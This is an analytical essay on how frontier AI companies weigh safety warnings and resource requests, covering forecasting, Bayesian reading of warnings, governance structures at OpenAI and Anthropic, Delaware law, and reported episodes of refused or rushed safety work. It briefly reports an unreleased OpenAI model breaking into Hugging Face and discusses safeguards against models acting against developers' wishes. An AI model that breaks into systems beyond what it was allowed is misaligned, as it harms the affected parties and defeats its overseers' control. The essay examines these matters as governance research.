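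The result surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 16% and 8%.

The same forecasters disagreed widely about how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. If the loss is $1 trillion, eliminating the risk is worth $50 million at the lower figure and $10 billion at the higher one. Learning the trial's result lowered the median only to 0.2%.

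Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a late 2025 survey in which experts predicted AI scores on a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks. But the institute had found similar underestimates on three other AI tests.

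Staff may overestimate the danger if they infer real-world harm from a test score, or underestimate it if they assume that next year's model will be only slightly better. Leaders therefore can't correct risk estimates by halving or doubling all of them.

### How much to believe a frequent warning

Suppose that 10 out of every 100 systems are dangerous. A safety team warns about 90% of the dangerous systems and 30% of the harmless ones, which makes nine correct warnings and 27 false alarms. When the team warns, the chance that the system is dangerous is 9 out of 36, or 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

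P(dangerous | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

Three quarters of this team's warnings are false alarms, so its leaders may start to see it as alarmist. But a warning still raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%, and a review without a warning lowers it to about 1.6%.

Whether a 25% chance of harm is enough to act on depends on the stakes. After a warning, a precaution that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm would cost more than four times as much as the precaution. Without any review, the harm would have to cost more than ten times as much, and after a review that produced no warning, more than 64 times as much.

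Leaders can't learn which systems are dangerous from a team that warns about every one. If 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, a warning from that team leaves the probability that a system is dangerous at 10%. A warning from a team that warns about 90% of dangerous systems and only 5% of harmless ones would raise it to 67%.

Two leaders can hear the same warning and reasonably reach different conclusions if they start with different estimates of how common dangerous systems are. One who starts out thinking that only 1% of systems are dangerous should raise her estimate to about 3%. Arguing about the team's reliability won't resolve their disagreement.

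Nobody knows a team's false-alarm rate exactly. If the company adds a safeguard after a warning and nothing goes wrong, the safeguard may have worked or the system may have been harmless all along. A correct warning can therefore look like a false alarm when the safeguard works.

### Inflated and trimmed requests

Staff know that their estimates affect what they get. If leaders habitually halve safety requests, a team that needs six weeks has a reason to ask for 12. Leaders can't tell which requests are inflated, so an honest team that asks for six weeks gets three, and next time it may ask for 12 too. Doubling requests would do little harm if every team did it, because each would get the time it needs.

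Fear of refusal can lead staff to request less time than they need. If leaders reject anything longer than four weeks, a team that needs six may ask for four and hope for an extension. The leaders may then approve the full request and believe they have allowed enough time for the whole job.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed person advising a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Under its assumptions, the adviser in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

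For example, suppose a safety job could take anywhere from zero to 12 weeks, with every length equally likely. The team knows the true length. The leader wants to grant exactly that, while the team wants one week more, and each considers a week too many as bad as a week too few. If the leader believed every number, a team that needed five weeks would ask for six. Once she learned to subtract a week, the team would ask for seven, and the exact number would soon be of little use to her.

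The team can still credibly tell her whether the job is small or large if the dividing line is four weeks. She grants two weeks for a small job, the midpoint between zero and four, and eight for a large one, the midpoint between four and 12. A team that needs exactly four weeks would like five, which is equally far from two and eight, so it has no preference between them. Teams that need less prefer two weeks and teams that need more prefer eight, so no team gains by lying.

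This is an inefficient way to communicate, because teams that need five weeks and teams that need 11 both get eight. If the team wanted three extra weeks instead of one, the words "small" and "large" would carry no information, and the leader would grant six weeks whatever she heard. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

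Leaders can also distort an estimate without anyone trying to mislead them. Jørgensen reports that people who know the budget or the hoped-for date produce estimates too close to it, usually without noticing. Researchers have found no reliable way to undo this. An executive who asks whether the monitoring could be ready in two weeks will probably get a less accurate estimate than one who doesn't suggest a date.

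### Getting better estimates

A range is more useful than a single number, but only if it is wide enough. Jørgensen found that when software staff give a minimum and a maximum, the range is consistently too narrow. He recommends basing the range on the errors in past estimates. If 18 of a team's last 20 projects took between 0.8 and 2.1 times as long as planned, a six-week estimate becomes a range of about five to 13 weeks. Leaders can then decide whether they could still meet the release date if the work took 13 weeks.

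Planners can also use past projects to correct the estimate itself. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method from Kahneman and Dan Lovallo in which planners find out how long similar projects took and compare the new project with them. This counters the habit of thinking only about the current plan. It is less useful for a safeguard that nobody has built before, because the planners have to decide which old projects are similar enough.

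Track records are harder to build for risk, because catastrophes are rare and a company can't wait for one to find out who was right. Staff can instead predict things that will soon be known, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test. But accurate predictions of this kind don't settle how likely a catastrophe is. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of a major outbreak, not far from the whole group's 0.3%.

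Leaders can reduce the incentive to inflate or trim requests by asking for evidence they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which advisers can say anything with models in which they can withhold information but not lie. A list of tasks, with records of how long similar tasks took, is closer to the second kind of model than an unsupported request for eight engineers, which fits the first.

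A second estimate helps most when the people who make it haven't seen the first. Jørgensen reports that averaging independent estimates usually works better than relying on one, especially when the estimators have different backgrounds. In planning poker, software developers write down their estimates separately and reveal them at the same time, so nobody can copy the most senior person. Buehler and colleagues' results suggest that engineers from a different team are also less likely to be too optimistic about work they won't be doing.

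The same applies to warnings. If a second team with the same error rates independently gives a warning too, the probability of danger rises from 25% to 50%. But if both teams relied on the same misleading test, the second warning adds little or nothing.

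## Who has the authority to overrule an estimate

Even when two independent teams agree on a warning, it is only advice. Someone with authority over the budget and the release date has to act on it. The largest AI companies have published who makes the final decision about releasing a dangerous model, but they have published much less about who settles ordinary requests for engineers or computing power.

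### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. He is also responsible for allocating resources to the safeguards, so one person can overrule both the risk estimate and the effort estimate. The advisory group can recommend longer-term investments that future models will need, and this is probably the best route for an expensive request.

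OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its advisory group for one-year terms, choose its chair, and may decide without it. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This limit has a sensible purpose, since advisers who could stall a release could also stall an emergency shutdown, but it also lets leaders release a model before the advisers have finished. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

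The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse him. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was originally a member of the committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds.

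That power is formally strong, but it is most useful for stopping a release. A team that wants live monitoring of internal test runs needs engineers long before there is a release to halt. The framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee when he rejects a recommendation, so the directors may have to find out for themselves. They also can't reverse a decision that nobody recorded, which is one reason the reviews OpenAI reportedly skipped in 2022 and 2023 matter.

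### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its next model, Astra, seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. A research manager can no longer skip it to save computing power, although senior leaders could still change the rule.

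OpenAI also said it would build safeguards earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff "may" take the result to the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee oversees the process.

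Reviews during training come early enough to help with a request like the one for live monitoring. But OpenAI still wrote the standard and judged its own compliance with it. In 2025 it had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and described the safeguards it would use, while it was still updating the framework.

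OpenAI also changed who prepares the estimates. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that responsibility for separate risks now lies with senior staff in existing teams.

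The case against the change is that it leaves no single team looking at every risk. A model may be dangerous only because it is good at both hacking and working alone for days, and two specialists who each study one ability could miss that. Specialists inside a product team may also find it harder to ask their colleagues to delay a launch. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, so staff had some reason to doubt that it would replace this one with something stronger.

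On the other hand, executives can easily ignore a central team, whose members may know less about a system than the engineers who built it. Companies have moved security specialists into engineering teams for this reason. The Next Web also points out that OpenAI slowed work on Astra after the reorganisation. That is some evidence that the new arrangement can lead to an expensive decision, though OpenAI made this one within weeks of a very public break-in. The reporting line probably matters more than the name of the team. If Jain controls the specialists' pay and promotion, they can oppose a product manager without much fear for their careers.

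### Anthropic

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made decisions about a model's danger level and safeguards. The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions, making sure the policy had enough resources, and telling the board about serious breaches. The company had to share the pair's decisions with the board and a separate trust before going ahead.

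The officer seems to have had more power than OpenAI's advisers because Anthropic's chief executive needed his agreement. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is an insider, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but he also has more to lose from a delay.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company to its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

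The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones voted for dismissal. This might work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it would be far too slow if a dangerous test run were due to start within days.

It is also unclear how freely the trust can choose its majority on the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust has four of the seven board seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills three of these directly but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee for the fourth. The founders are expected to control that committee, and KSL confirms that Daniela Amodei, the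 company's president and a co-founder, will sit on it. If this is right, the trust can get its majority only by choosing a fourth director the founders accept.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Any new shareholders who want less safety spending can complain or sell, but they can't outvote the co-founders. The co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven co-founders, meaning at least four, decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

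The listing therefore protects the founders' discretion over safety spending, because shareholders can't force them to cut or raise the budget. The trust remains the main check, though Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic's listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, they can sue a public benefit corporation whose directors fail to balance profit against its other duties. They need 2% of the shares if the company is private, and either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, if it is listed. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so the listing cut the minimum stake from roughly $22 billion to $2 million. Winning would still be very hard, because a court will normally accept the directors' balance if they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

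### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta also set thresholds for dangerous abilities, according to METR's comparison, but they leave more of the decision to internal committees. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sends plans for handling a dangerous model to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as several internal safety councils. It's hard to tell from this which council would have the final say if they disagreed, or whether any could overrule the chief executive.

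Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to senior leaders. It also requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk level if the company can't reduce the risk. But Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who challenge him. Meta has nothing like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Discretion and rules fixed in advance

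A leader with discretion can simply refuse live monitoring. If the company has a rule that no long test may run without monitoring, she has to change the rule or break it, and the staff will probably notice. Leaders can also write rules before they know which product will be late. But a rule can require the wrong thing. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023 and later concluded that the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building.

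Anthropic's policy contained the best-known rule of this kind. From 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old system with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

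Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company had also hoped its policy would lead governments and rivals to adopt similar limits, but this had mostly not happened. It thought any company would need government help to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from a determined foreign state.

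This argument can be right. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year and a careless rival has a 3% chance. If the careful company stops, it removes its own 1%, but some of its customers and engineers move to the rival, which can then build more dangerous systems. The pause is worthwhile if the rival's chance rises to 3.5%, because the total falls from about 4%, but it makes things worse if the rival's chance rises to 4.5%. The outcome depends on how much one company's pause speeds up the others, which nobody has measured.

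Critics reply that every company can use the same excuse. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so the condition might never bind any company. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft, told Time that the change was understandable but that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without setting off an alarm.

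I think the critics are right that a promise with this exception is no longer much of a rule.

Whether Anthropic was wrong to drop it is a separate question that depends on how rivals would have behaved. The company's later statements don't settle that question. Mowshowitz reads the October share filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release. These positions conflict if taking that long would mean falling behind rivals.

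OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Now it can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It has to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

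### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A written rule also needs someone to interpret it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards its own framework required in case a model acts against its developers' wishes. The release was potentially a breach of SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

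OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only if a model was also capable of "long-range autonomy", meaning it could work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this capability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test for autonomy.

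The framework's wording gives OpenAI a little support. Its table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risks column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and doesn't mention autonomy. A reader could reasonably use the first column to interpret the second, but someone who followed the safeguards column as written would have built the protections. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

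The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whether or not OpenAI's narrower reading of the rule was right, the company explained it in the safety report released with the model. A company that clarifies a rule when following it would be expensive has kept most of its discretion. The Midas Project suggested settling the meaning before the release, which would at least have let staff object while the safeguards could still be built.

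### What outside rules demand

The European Union comes closest to regulating the effort estimate. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to assign responsibility for managing severe risks at every level, including the board, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

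OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53, makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in Europe. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions, so the chief executive's authority is unchanged. It sets no minimum budget or staffing level for safety, which leaves room to argue about how much is enough.

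SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance that will make them follow their frameworks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the $500 million measure in the earlier example. The law's rules on anonymous reports may have more effect. A company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder to leave a report unanswered, but the rules cover only reports of a violation or a catastrophic danger.

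The White House accord of September 2026 is broader and weaker, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could still make a difference if the companies let it see rejected requests as well as completed safety tests.

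### What directors owe under Delaware law

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts rarely hold directors liable for bad decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted in good faith, on reasonable information and in what they believed to be the company's interest. A board that studied and discussed the $500 million measure before rejecting it would almost certainly avoid liability, even if a disaster followed.

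Directors who never looked for problems are at greater risk of liability. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. The company paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments as a result. The court approved a settlement that required little of the directors, but said that directors could be liable for a sustained failure to oversee the company. In practice, a shareholder has to show that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it.

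*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It's easy to argue that the safety of AI models is equally central to an AI company.

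These cases give a board good reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but much less reason to accept their recommendations, since an informed refusal is still a business judgment. In the 2009 *Citigroup* case, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed claims against directors who had missed warning signs about risky mortgages, because failing to foresee a business risk is different from failing to stop illegal conduct. SB 53 may narrow that gap for AI companies, because ignoring their own safety frameworks can now be illegal.

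Executives also have oversight duties. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for and report serious problems in their own areas. This duty would presumably apply to a responsible scaling officer. But shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and the outsiders who would bear $90 billion of the losses in the earlier example get nothing.

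### Whether formal power changes outcomes

The legal right to remove a chief executive may not be enough to keep one out. OpenAI's board clearly had that right when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. But nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it tried to replace a popular chief executive.

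Banks provide better statistical evidence, because there are many of them and they publish their losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied roughly 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how powerful each bank's risk managers were, based partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also included how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

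Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower "tail risk" in the next, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 a year. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more careful than others.

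The study's finding could still be misleading if a bank's leaders became more cautious and promoted the risk officer at the same time, since the officer's status would then reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Bank losses are also frequent enough to measure, whereas an AI company might go years without a disaster whether or not its safety staff had any power. The study may be most useful to AI companies as a guide to what to look for. Its index measured pay, rank and access to the board, and an advisory group would not score very highly on it if members served one-year terms and the chief executive could remove them at any time.

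Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that American banks did better in the financial crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. This is also a correlation, but an expected one, because an officer who reports only to the chief executive can't easily tell the directors that the chief executive is wrong.

Ratings of AI companies are less helpful. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management, including their governance. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated none of them better than weak. The scores are based largely on what companies publish, so a company can improve its score by writing a better policy. A year after OpenAI came second, its staff were warning executives about poorly monitored test runs. One case can't discredit a rating, but nobody has yet shown that a higher score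 leads a company to accept more costly requests.

### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues that each company should have auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Banks and other large companies already have such auditors. They would check whether the company's process for deciding if a model is safe works, but wouldn't make that decision themselves. They would also tell the directors what they found and give whistleblowers someone to approach.

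Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that executives can win them over, and that they may not know enough to spot a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, where the people best able to judge a safety test often work for the team that ran it. A company could lend engineers from another team to its auditors, but those engineers would later have to return to their old jobs and bosses.

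Even auditors with little technical knowledge could go through every safety request from the past year and count how many resulted in the requested staff, how many moved a release date, and how many never got an answer. Directors and outsiders can't do this now. Bypassing would be harder for auditors to detect because it leaves no request to count. To find those cases, they would have to start from a list of every model the company had trained and ask to see each one's review.

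## Requests and warnings that AI companies refused or left unanswered

Outsiders have no count of safety requests, so they rely on a few episodes that leaked or came up in court. The best-documented ones all happened at OpenAI. Reporters and lawyers have had more chances to look inside that company because a co-founder sued it, several safety researchers criticised it in public after leaving, and its models broke into another company's systems. The episodes therefore don't prove that OpenAI refuses more often than its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company seemed to have had very bad security. According to the version of the article in DT Next, he added that other AI companies were not much better.

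### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a senior researcher. OpenAI said that nobody yet knew how to control such a system, and it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then to the problem over four years.

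Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that senior staff at OpenAI routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra computing power, even though the team's total allocation never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed each team's regular allocation every quarter, and researchers could request this extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

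According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team actually received an estimated 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do crucial research. The company then disbanded the team and offered its roughly 25 remaining members other work. The team had published one notable paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

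OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike's posts, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing current models and less on theories about future ones. This could be a serious reason to give the team fewer chips, since a leader might believe the company would learn more about safety by using 1,000 chips to test the next model. But Altman and Brockman explained this approach publicly only after the team's leaders had left.

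OpenAI later interpreted the pledge more broadly. In a 2024 letter to American senators, it wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement partly supports this, since it described the Superalignment team as OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said that many other teams would contribute. However, it dedicated the chips to controlling superintelligent AI, not to safety work in general. Under the broader interpretation, OpenAI might count the chips it uses to stop ChatGPT from answering dangerous questions toward the pledge.

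The pledge was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, each providing one chip-year of computing for every year it ran.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
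| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2% for three years, then the remainder | 200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

If OpenAI meant to provide most of the chips in the fourth year, the 1–2% that the New Yorker reported would have been roughly on schedule. The refusals in the first year therefore don't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which runs until July 2027. But the team would have had good reason to feel misled if it expected 2,000 chips and got 200, and OpenAI disbanded it long before the fourth year began.

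The percentages may also refer to different totals. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its supply of chips has grown since. If the invented company had 40,000 chips a year later, 1–2% of them would be 400–800 chips, or 4–8% of the original 10,000, which is still far below 20%. Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the July 2023 total and agreed that the team got nowhere near 20%.

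The evidence that leaders refused the team's requests is fairly good, because Leike complained about the shortage under his own name and several other people gave Kahn similar accounts. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start. Most of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

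We have no comparison with other teams. Chips were scarce, and if leaders also rejected most flex requests from product teams, we can infer little from the refusals about how they valued safety. But the leaders had chosen the 20% figure themselves and announced it publicly, so they couldn't dismiss it as an inflated request from staff. Of the responses described earlier, this one most resembles an unfunded promise.

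### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had to test GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni) under a new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. The company's leaders had already set a May launch date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up the tests to meet that date. The team had about a week, and one of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

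Before anyone asked, the leaders had in effect decided how long testing could take. The case is closer to a rushed review, the milder form of bypassing. None of these accounts describes an employee formally asking for a longer test and being refused.

OpenAI's leaders kept to the May launch date for the model but delayed its voice feature until the autumn because safety tests on the feature were continuing.

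Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team said staff had completed all the tests on a compressed timeline, but admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

The staff's complaint and the company's denial could both be true, because a team can run every planned test and still do the work badly if it is rushed. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers usually have to try several ways of getting it to do so, and they need time to investigate odd results. A week may be plenty to run a set of automated questions, but it leaves little time to change the questions or build a safeguard if the answers are worrying.

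The earlier example of a safety team that catches 90% of dangerous systems gives a rough idea of the effect of hurrying a review. In that example, a review without a warning left a 1.6% chance that the system was dangerous. If hurrying cut the share of dangerous systems the team catches to 60%, with no change in false alarms, that chance would rise to 6%. A precaution that fully prevents the harm would then be worth taking if the harm would cost more than about 17 times as much as the precaution, compared with 64 times after the slower review. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that it completed the tests.

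Before the testing began, OpenAI also invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. One source cited this as proof that the company had decided to release the model before knowing if it was safe. The invitation is weaker evidence than the source suggests, because OpenAI could have cancelled the party. The fixed launch date matters more. If the leaders would have launched the model on that date whatever the tests showed, the tests could not have affected the decision, however well staff did them. The staff accounts don't establish what the leaders would have done after a bad result.

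It is fairly certain that testing was rushed, because someone who spoke for the preparedness team conceded it. It is much less certain whether the rush made the results wrong. An uneventful launch wouldn't settle this, since even in the hurried example, 94 out of 100 systems that pass are harmless.

### A model that allegedly skipped review

Other evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews came from a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns its rival xAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. His lawyers argued that the company had also neglected safety.

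According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. When Molo asked about this, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on charity governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

If Molo was right about GPT-4 Turbo, the normal process was bypassed, and nobody had the chance to use it to estimate the model's risk.

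A company that skips a review has no results from it to show whether the model is harmless. In the earlier example, 90 out of 100 systems are harmless, so a company that skipped every review would usually see nothing go wrong. Its leaders could easily conclude that the reviews would have been a waste of time, and then release one of the ten dangerous systems without a review.

Directors also cannot object to a missing review unless they know about it. Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until November 2023, testified that the company's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

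Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" between them. OpenAI also called as a witness Zico Kolter, who chairs its board's safety committee. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 of its employees worked on safety. However, Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he was not a director when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo.

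The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is weak. Molo made his claim as a lawyer, and the judge reminded jurors that lawyers' statements are not facts. Schizer only gave his opinion of what the claim would mean if it were true. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. Musk also stood to gain from any damage to OpenAI, which competes with xAI.

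On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on timing, it didn't settle whether the company had skipped any reviews. OpenAI could largely settle that by publishing the dates on which it reviewed and released each model.

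### Warnings about monitoring

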